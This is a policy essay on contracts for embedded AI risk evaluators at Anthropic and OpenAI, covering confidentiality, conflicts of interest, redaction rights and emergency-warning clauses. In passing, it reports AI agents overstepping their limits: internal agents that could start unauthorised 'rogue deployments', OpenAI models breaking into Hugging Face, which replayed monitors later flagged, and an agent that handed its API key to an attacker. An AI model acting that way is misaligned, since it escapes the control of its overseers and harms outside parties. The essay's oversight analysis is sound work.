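Anthropic limits employee-like access to a small METR team under an enforceable contract. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the rest of METR, including researchers working with Anthropic on other projects, is walled off from the team's work. The team can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from a few categories such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture. Anthropic withholds architecture because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and could leak it by accident. It also considers architecture rarely relevant to risk, and can approve an exception when it is.

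The wall matters because METR also assesses OpenAI. Without it, a team member could mention Anthropic's training methods over lunch to a colleague about to visit OpenAI. But the wall also stops colleagues from checking the team's reasoning, and a team of six that spends months with one company could come to share that company's view without anyone noticing. METR could reduce this risk by clearing one or two senior people to review the team's conclusions without joining its daily work. These reviewers would sign the same contract and should not work on OpenAI.

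Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. One of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, does not fully meet this standard. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the pooled fund or government money that Anthropic would prefer does not exist yet.

OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessments. A cooling-off period has to delay staff moves from the evaluator to the developer it has just assessed, which protects the public in the same way as the bank statute. It also has to delay moves to the developer's competitors to protect the developer's secrets, which the bank statute is not meant to do.

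The second kind is hard to create by contract. METR is based in California, which generally voids agreements that stop people from taking another job and now forbids employers to include most such terms in contracts. A developer can still decide not to hire anyone who assessed it within the past year, and say so publicly. An evaluator can offer departing staff a paid notice period during which they see no new files. An agreement between several companies not to hire an evaluator's staff might break antitrust law, so it needs legal review. A firm bar on joining a rival would require a statute. Until one exists, the developer's main protections are a duty of secrecy that continues after the job ends and limits on what each person sees.

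### Letting a developer approve its examiners

OpenAI has to review and approve the people Transluce embeds. According to Transluce, OpenAI may screen them for security or confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. There is a good case for such checks, because a stolen copy of a model's weights cannot be recalled and a small nonprofit may be unable to discover that an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. The developer also knows things the evaluator does not, such as whether an applicant once left the company with files.

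But an approval right also lets the company influence who judges it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Suppose an evaluator hired one of them. That person would know which internal records to ask for, and OpenAI could sincerely call them a confidentiality risk. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had rejected a security risk or a well-informed critic.

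A developer's right to reject an evaluator's staff can influence the evaluator even if the developer never rejects anyone. An evaluator that wants to start on time will propose people it expects the developer to accept, and staff who hope to join the team may become careful about what they post online. Banks have no such right over their examiners, and the examiners have kept the banks' secrets reasonably well.

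A developer should therefore be able to object to a named person but not to choose the team. A workable clause would:

- limit objections to listed grounds, such as a failed background check, a previous breach of confidence or a current financial interest, and exclude anything the person has published or said in public;
- require written reasons within five working days, after which the person counts as approved;
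- send disputes to someone neither side controls, who can see security evidence that the evaluator cannot;
- let the evaluator publish how many people the developer rejected and on which grounds, without naming them;
- allow removal during an assessment only for a breach of the agreement, or for up to a week while someone investigates a suspected one.

Transluce already has part of this. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a better judge than the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still on OpenAI's side of the agreement. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined, and it should do the same for any staff OpenAI rejects.

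### How METR keeps secrets

A developer has less reason to vet each member of an evaluator's staff if the evaluator has good rules of its own. METR published an outline of its rules in February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the people evaluating that model can run it or read its answers.

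Much of the policy concerns ordinary conversation. New staff train one-to-one with a colleague who plays someone asking awkward questions about METR's work. The policy warns that saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal by elimination which models METR does have. It also lists as risks calendar entries that anyone can read on a meeting-room display, and staff forecasts on public prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and praises people who take care, which should make staff more willing to report their own mistakes.

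METR's staff may not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that every company's models are still far from managing a particular task. This limit seems right, because a casual remark from someone with inside access can reveal confidential information even if it sounds like an opinion. But the rule restricts comments on all developers, so the public would lose a lot if METR's official reports were not free to criticise them.

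Two security incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that an AI model had largely written. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for its API key, then used about $600,000 worth of access to public models over three weeks (METR, 2026). METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations often produce heavy traffic and strange errors, and because the developer had provided the access for free, so METR received no bill.

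In May, hackers who seemed to want access to frontier models tried METR's public systems with stolen passwords, phishing messages and AI agents that searched for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results, which was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive material. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR had taken the vulnerable service down at the start of the attack but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It found no evidence that the hackers had reached any non-public data.

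The researcher in the first incident had no access to sensitive information, so rules that applied only to people with such access would not have prevented the theft. In the second, a database held files that belonged at a higher confidentiality level, so the levels did not protect them. METR has since hired a security lead, tightened its rules on putting credentials on personal devices, and separated its public systems from its internal ones. METR's decision to publish all this should encourage developers, because an evaluator that hides its own near misses is a poor choice to examine theirs.

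### Clauses for the agreement

These terms should apply to everyone who can see confidential files, including reviewers and technical support staff. A government overseer would add to its staff rules any terms that the law does not already cover.

- Holdings. No team member, spouse or dependent child may own shares, options or debt in a frontier developer, except through a broad fund. A former employee who cannot sell private shares stays off work on that company and its competitors.
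- Gifts. Staff accept no gifts, travel or loans from a developer. They may use the desk, equipment and computing power that the assessment needs, and may buy the developer's products on ordinary terms. The evaluator discloses any free model access and its approximate value.
- Jobs. Staff disclose work for any developer in the past four years. Anyone who wants to discuss a job with a developer tells the overseer first, and anyone whom a developer approaches reports it within one working day. They stop work on that company and its competitors until the talks end. The developer will not hire anyone who assessed it within the past year, and the duty of secrecy continues after staff leave.
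- Outside work. Staff need written approval for consulting, investing advice or paid forecasting about AI. They may not trade or bet on anything about which they have confidential information.
- Speech. Staff may criticise any developer using public information. They keep non-public information for agreed reports and for the emergency channels that the agreement allows.
- Devices. Confidential files stay on managed devices, never on personal computers, cloud accounts or AI tools. If the developer supplies the devices, it may monitor them for security but may not read the team's notes or drafts to learn what it is going to conclude.

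## Agreeing what is published and who may redact it

Evaluators who keep a developer's secrets still need to tell the public what they concluded. Developers accept this in principle but want some control over the text. A publication veto lets a developer block a report, while a redaction right lets it remove information. A redaction right is better for readers, but if it is broad, it can leave them with a conclusion they cannot check.

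### From secrecy agreements to reports without a veto

METR ran its first pilot evaluations with AI developers under nondisclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs. In 2024 it published *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* to correct the impression that it was already auditing the companies. Whether it could take on that role depended partly on whether the companies were willing to give it access.

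By August 2025 METR could publish a detailed report on OpenAI's GPT-5, but OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve it first. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances about the model, some longer extracts from its reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a report METR did not intend as formal oversight. Embedded evaluators' reports are supposed to hold the company to account, so by the same reasoning they need better terms.

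METR began publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, under terms that let Anthropic veto the reviews. METR could read the unredacted reports, so it could also give the public a second opinion on the redactions. In March 2026, it assessed the redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026).

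However, a company can also withhold information by leaving it out of its report, which requires no redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on non-public evidence that Anthropic's next risk report had left out, but did not assess whether the omission was appropriate. An evaluator should be free to comment on omissions as well as redactions.

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies at once, in four steps:

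1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and to non-public evidence about how well they controlled their AI agents.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public evidence that METR could release, according to METR's account in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.
4. METR published a joint report with six main findings.

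The companies let METR publish a conclusion they probably disliked. METR found that their internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without the company's knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. METR thanked the companies for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

A company could also withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. This term may have helped METR recruit competing companies for an untried exercise. It should not become standard, because the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave quietly.

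In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One idea under discussion was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but few engineers would voice doubts about a model to evaluators while a colleague was observing. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. Any publication agreement has to cover information of this kind.

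### What Anthropic lets evaluators publish

Anthropic announced terms that give it no veto over METR's risk assessments (Boero, 2026). It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes).

Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lower tiers see less and have less freedom to publish. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic acknowledges that it approves new evaluators' reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Besides METR and Accenture, the company is working with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and is in early talks with several others.

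It is reasonable to start a new evaluator on stricter terms, since it has not yet shown that it can keep secrets. But if the developer decides when the evaluator moves to a less strict tier, the evaluator has a reason to avoid annoying the developer. A fixed probation would reduce this pressure. For example, the developer's right of approval could end automatically after two reports without a leak.

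METR's team never sees some information, such as customer data, but it does see other information that the public does not. Anthropic says it withholds this second kind from the public because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

The second category, information about computing power and training, is much harder to limit. This information is central to any assessment of how fast a company's AI is improving, whereas instructions for getting past a safeguard are easy to recognise and few readers need them. Someone has to decide whether a particular sentence belongs in the category. If the developer decides alone, even honest staff will tend to judge their own company's information sensitive.

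### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its assessors. The table compares two of those agreements with the terms of METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

| Assessment | What the developer may cut | What the evaluator may say about the cuts | Another important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed | Anthropic could decline requests for information |
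| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No published results about internal-only models |

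Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are the best of the three on redactions. They rule out redacting a finding just because it makes OpenAI look bad, and they let Apollo explain how redactions affected its case. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". It will publish two reports, and both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

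Formally, OpenAI can only "request" redactions from both assessors, but Transluce lists this right as a restriction on its editorial control. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it can follow the process for access disputes, which ends at the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, but the committee's members owe duties to the Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI's success, so they are not neutral judges of what would harm OpenAI commercially.

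The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This term is valuable because the committee can halt a model's release. But if the committee reads something alarming and does nothing, the public may never know.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in the internal one. It could publish only the first result, which would falsely reassure readers. The right to disclose restrictions might not help, because Transluce's published conclusions would concern only released models and might be sound for those models.

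OpenAI has an understandable interest in keeping unreleased products secret. But METR has published conclusions drawn from internal models at several companies, including OpenAI, without revealing the products. A time limit on secrecy would protect the same interest while keeping less from readers.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The best reason for a delay is an unfixed security flaw, and software researchers already have a convention for those. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker could extend that deadline indefinitely, it would have less reason to hurry.

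Because terms vary so much, readers need to know which ones applied to a report. Transluce will document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard, which covers access, transparency and conflicts of interest. A common form makes it easier to compare evaluations and to notice when a developer has tightened its terms. But disclosing a bad term does not fix it, and Bak-Coleman's example of the job talks at Anthropic shows that a truthfully completed form can still omit something important.

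### How METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 is the best available test of how redaction works, because its subject was commercially sensitive and important to the public. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, each model may help build the next one sooner, leaving outsiders less time to respond.

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Even so, METR got more access than it expected.

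Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

- In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score.
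- Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in the rate of progress. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

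### What readers lost to the redactions

Most of METR's most informative evidence is redacted. Readers can still see the benchmark analysis, but that analysis alone is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on an acceleration factor of about two partly because of the redacted evidence, so a reader who finds 1.4 more plausible cannot tell whether that evidence rules it out.

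The redactions also make it harder to judge what caused the acceleration. Acceleration due to hiring should slow when the company stops hiring, while acceleration due to AI could compound. The public version omits some of the evidence METR used to choose between such explanations. The METR team was not unanimous, and readers cannot tell whether the dissenters had the better argument. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

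People who repeat a conclusion tend to leave out its uncertainty. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that this applied only to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explained the limits carefully and still considered the central finding significant, noting that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That reading is sensible, but it relies more on trust in METR than on evidence Lorica could check.

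METR used its right to describe the redactions to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. A few redactions, though, were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic also let METR publish an awkward comparison of its public and private risk reports. The public report, from August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

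METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not redact this unfavourable finding, which is good evidence that it did not abuse its right to redact in this case, although outsiders cannot check the passages it did remove.

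METR began the assessment two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so it is an imperfect test of them. The redaction right for the assessment covered all non-public information, not just the sensitive findings those terms describe. Later reports will show whether the narrower right gives readers more evidence.

### Why a verdict is not enough

A reviewer's verdict can hide weaknesses in a developer's evidence, as an earlier METR review shows. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

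If METR had published only its verdict, readers would have learned that it agreed with Anthropic, but not that Anthropic had reasoned badly. The bad reasoning matters more for the next model, when the true answer may be less reassuring. METR recommended a larger survey with better questions and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Publishing evidence also lets other experts correct the evaluator. Much of the redacted material in the November assessment was ambiguous, and a small team can easily overlook one way of reading such evidence. Outside researchers would have different experience and fewer ties to the company. Publication protects a good evaluator too, because critics who suspect it of being too friendly to the company can check its work.

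Anthropic replies that publishing some evidence would do harm. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he conceded the cuts left outsiders less able to verify METR's work, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets that might help rivals speed up. Anyone who fears a race between developers has a safety reason to keep such secrets unpublished.

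This argument is strong for a training method that a rival could copy within weeks. It is weaker for evidence that shows only how much faster a company has become, since knowing that a rival is progressing twice as fast does not tell an engineer how to do the same. That evidence might still persuade competitors to invest more in the same approach, so the concern has some basis. But the concern is strongest when a company is accelerating fastest, which is also when the public most needs the evidence.

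Evidence that would help someone build a weapon or disable a safeguard should stay secret for as long as it is dangerous, however much readers would learn from it. Anthropic did not give preventing misuse as the aim of its November redactions, which concerned other AI developers. An agreement should require a developer to state its reason for redacting, because commercial secrets usually lose their value before dangerous information becomes safe to publish.

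Developers may also give evaluators less access if they expect everything the evaluators see to be published. METR saw more than it had expected to, and Anthropic's broad right to redact may be part of the reason. The practical compromise is to publish as much of the evidence as possible in a less revealing form, and to let someone outside the company read the rest.

Suppose a new training method cuts the time for an experiment from ten days to four. The evaluator could publish that one important type of experiment now takes less than half as long, without describing the method or giving the number of days. Readers could then judge how strong the evidence is without a rival learning much about how to match the speedup.

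### Model clauses

Governments have faced a similar problem with official secrets. A 2009 US executive order allows officials to classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories, and forbids classifying anything to prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of law. An interagency panel hears appeals from people who requested a document and did not receive all of it. In most of the documents it has ruled on, the panel has released at least some of what an agency wanted to withhold. The agencies were already bound by these rules, which suggests that written limits work much better when someone else can enforce them.

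The following clauses are for an independent evaluator. A government supervisor should hear the developer's objections but decide for itself what to publish, and the developer can then challenge that decision in court.

- Closed categories. The developer may redact only details that would materially help someone cause serious harm or attack its systems, technical details that would materially help a competitor build or run models, personal and customer data, and privileged legal advice. It may not add a category after the assessment begins. "Non-public information" is not a category, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.
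- Unfavourable findings. The developer may not remove a finding because it is embarrassing, might attract a regulator or might lower the share price. If a finding contains a real secret, the evaluator rewrites it to leave out the secret and keep the finding.
- Deadlines. The developer has ten working days from receiving the draft to mark each proposed cut with its category and a reason. Anything it does not mark can be published. The evaluator then has five working days to accept, reword or dispute each cut, and a referee has five more to decide. These limits are generous, since METR published its November assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic.
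- Delays. An unfixed security flaw can hold back the passage that describes it for up to 90 days. The rest of the report comes out on time.
- Internal-only models. The evaluator may publish results about an internal model when the developer releases it or after six months, whichever comes first. Until then it may report its conclusions without identifying the model or describing features that would reveal a planned product.
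- Explaining the cuts. For each important cut, the evaluator may publish the category, the kind of evidence, the conclusion it bears on and the direction in which it points. It may also give its estimate with and without the redacted evidence. For instance, it could write that the public evidence alone suggests a figure between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the redacted evidence narrows this to between 1.5 and 2.5. If even that would reveal a secret, it can use broader ranges.
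- Early endings. The evaluator may announce that an assessment has begun and, if either side ends it early, say so and explain why in general terms.
- A second reader. The developer's board committee gets the complete report. So does one qualified person outside both organisations, who reads it on the developer's premises and publishes a short statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
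- Expiry. Redactions to protect against competitors end after a year unless the referee renews them. Redactions to prevent serious harm last until the danger has passed, and the referee reviews them every two years.
- The referee. Both sides choose a referee before the work starts, for a fixed term, and share the cost. The referee needs technical advice, signs the same secrecy terms as the evaluator, and may have no financial interest in any frontier developer. Neither side can dismiss the referee over a decision. The developer has to show that a cut fits its category. If the referee is genuinely unsure, the passage stays out for three months and then comes back for a final decision, because nobody can withdraw a secret once it is public.

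## Writing the exceptions

Under the publication terms above, a disputed passage can take twenty working days to reach readers. An evaluator who finds a developer's agents inside a hospital's computers cannot wait that long. The agreement therefore has to state when the overseer may break its promises. An overseer should also refuse to make certain promises at all.

### Five promises to refuse

- Silence about an imminent danger. The people who might be hurt never agreed to the bargain. An overseer that had kept quiet before a disaster would also lose the public's trust, and its approval would then be worth little to any developer.
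- Immunity for deliberate or criminal acts. A developer could otherwise plan a violation and schedule the confession. An act is deliberate if someone with authority over the work knew that it broke a safety rule or created a serious danger, and went ahead. Aviation also denies its waiver after accidents, and an AI regulator could do the same where someone has died or suffered serious injury. Near misses should stay eligible, because they are what an overseer most needs to hear about.
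- Protection for false statements. Lying to a US federal agency about something material is already a crime, with up to five years in prison. Lying to a private evaluator usually isn't, so the contract should withdraw protection from anything a developer knowingly misstates or hides. Honest mistakes stay protected if the developer corrects them promptly, and an engineer who told the truth keeps their protection even if a manager lied.
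- Secrecy from courts and lawmakers with a lawful claim. Agencies can ask a congressional committee to keep a file confidential but cannot make it do so. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it. The agreement should define a lawful claim as a valid court order or subpoena, or a formal request from a committee with authority over the subject. Letters from individual members do not count. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes one that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October, with 11 sets of questions. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer it.
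- Help in silencing employees. The overseer should not agree to report who has spoken to it, help trace a leak to the press, or refuse to hear staff whom the developer has not chosen. If it did, employees would be right to treat it as part of management.

### How a vague exception ruins the promise

A developer's lawyer will object that exceptions can undo the rest of the agreement. If the overseer may disclose a file whenever "the public interest" requires it, the developer has to assume that any embarrassing file might qualify, so it will share less.

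Psychotherapy offers some evidence for this worry. In 1969 a patient at the University of California told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim, because "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Many states adopted similar duties. The economist Griffin Edwards later compared states that did so at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. Other differences between the states could account for part of the result, but it suggests that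 adding an exception can make people less safe.

California kept the duty but narrowed it in 1985 with a law that limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under the law, therapists could discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

An AI agreement can follow the same approach. It should contain a short, closed list of exceptions, define each one by facts that someone can check afterwards, and name the official who may invoke it. The overseer should not be able to add an exception for files it already holds. A developer can then see that the exceptions do not cover ordinary embarrassing secrets, though one with a truly dangerous secret will still hesitate.

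### An emergency clause, step by step

Suppose an embedded evaluator is reading logs on a Friday evening and finds that an internal agent has obtained passwords for a water company's control system. A monitor raised an alert, but nobody at the developer has opened it. A workable clause would run as follows:

1. Threshold. The evaluator needs specific evidence, such as logs or test results, of a real chance that within 30 days someone will die or be seriously injured, an essential service will fail, or a model will escape the developer's control. The developer must also not have contained the danger. The chance need not exceed 50%. The stolen passwords qualify. A gap in monitoring that no model has exploited does not, and neither does METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because there is time to publish those in the ordinary way.
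2. Decision. The agreement names one senior person at the evaluator and a deputy. Whoever found the problem takes it to them, and they decide within six hours after consulting at least one technical expert. They write down their reasons, including when they decide to stay silent.
3. Notice. The evaluator calls a contact whom the developer keeps available at all hours. The developer gets up to 12 hours to contain the danger and prove it, or to show that the evaluator has misread the logs. The evaluator can skip this wait if the harm has already begun or if it has evidence that managers are concealing the problem.
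4. Whom to warn. The warning goes first to people who can prevent the harm, in this case the water company and the federal cybersecurity agency. California's Office of Emergency Services also takes reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, so an evaluator can use that channel. A public announcement comes last, and only if people need to protect themselves. The water company should hear even if the developer has shut the agent down, because its passwords are still compromised.
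5. How much to reveal. The evaluator describes what is happening, which systems are at risk and what the recipient should do. The water company needs to know which passwords to change. It doesn't need the model's architecture, the training method or the name of the engineer who ignored the alert.
6. Review. Within 30 days the referee who settles publication disputes examines the decision. If the evaluator acted honestly and reasonably on what it knew, neither it nor its staff owe damages, even if the danger turns out to have been a false alarm. The developer may not end the evaluator's access over the warning before the review is complete. The referee also reads the written decisions to stay silent, and publishes how often the evaluator considered using the clause and how often it did.

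The deadlines have to be this short. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI replayed the records of its models' July break-in at Hugging Face through new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours before it happened. If an evaluator had seen such an alert at once, six hours for a decision and 12 for OpenAI's reply would have left about 12 hours to warn Hugging Face. A replay overstates a monitor's performance because the designers know what they are hoping to catch, so the real margin might be smaller.

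Unfortunately, the 30-day limit will exclude some grave dangers, such as a model that seems likely to become uncontrollable in a year. But experts disagree about such forecasts, and an evaluator free to break confidentiality over them could do so at almost any time. These forecasts belong in the evaluator's published conclusions, which the developer cannot veto under the terms above.

### Who has a duty to warn

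The law sometimes requires officials to warn people. Under the Human Rights Act, British public authorities must respect the right to life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that this right can require them to act when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime. Britain's AI Security Institute could not waive that duty in a memorandum.

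American law is patchier. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally oblige officials to protect people from private violence, so a duty to warn has to come from another source. A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies to warn people of specific, credible and impending threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. The directive applies to the National Security Agency, which takes part in the TRAINS Taskforce, but not to CAISI. Two officials who read the same test result could therefore have different duties. A government overseer's agreement should list the duties of every agency taking part and state that it does not limit them.

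The intelligence directive lets agencies waive the duty in some circumstances, but a senior officer has to confirm the decision. That requirement is also worth copying, because it is a good protection against everyone in an organisation assuming that someone else has raised the alarm.

Private evaluators, by contrast, usually have no legal duty to warn strangers, and their contracts may forbid it. OpenAI's testing agreements permit disclosures that a law or court requires, but this does not help an evaluator with no legal duty to speak. Transluce can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, but the terms it has announced do not mention a right to warn anyone outside OpenAI. American courts often refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause that would conceal a crime. But an evaluator still needs written permission to warn others, because otherwise it would have to break its contract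 before learning whether a court would enforce the clause.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Most of what an evaluator learns about a danger will come from employees, and one case has made many of them nervous. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident independently. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

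On October 9, OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

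OpenAI's statement responded to a letter the three had published the day before, addressed to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press and say they did not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies while these "were being developed in real time". Balesni, who was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

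OpenAI reportedly also checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with another outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the safety group Redwood Research. According to Constantin, the researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the two accounts may be partly compatible. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR but had a rule about how to do so, which he broke or which nobody had explained to him. Disappearing messages are common among people who care about privacy, but they prevent an employer from checking what an employee shared and the employee from proving their innocence. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals as proof that self-policing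 is risky. One disputed case cannot prove that much, but it does show that a developer can dismiss an outside auditor's main contact without giving a public reason that anyone can check.

Whoever is right about the dismissal, an engineer who hears that METR's contact lost his job, and who cannot find out why, will probably say less to the next evaluator. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would also serve OpenAI's interests, since it is much easier to defend dismissing someone for breaking one.

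### How Apollo Research may talk to staff

Six weeks later OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, with formal rules on contact. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive, NPR reports. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx, so they cannot easily find out whom to ask for.

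Suppose an engineer who is not on the list knows that a monitor fails every weekend, and she emails Apollo to ask for a conversation. Apollo has to tell OpenAI that she made contact before she has explained why. That won't bother an engineer with a routine question, but one who thinks her manager is hiding a fault will probably never send the email.

In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a similar rule. A form that KBR gave to witnesses in some internal investigations warned that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The commission knew of nobody the form had silenced, but thought the warning could discourage people from reporting. The regulation that the commission enforced protects only communication with the commission, so OpenAI's terms do not break it,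 but the same reasoning applies to them.

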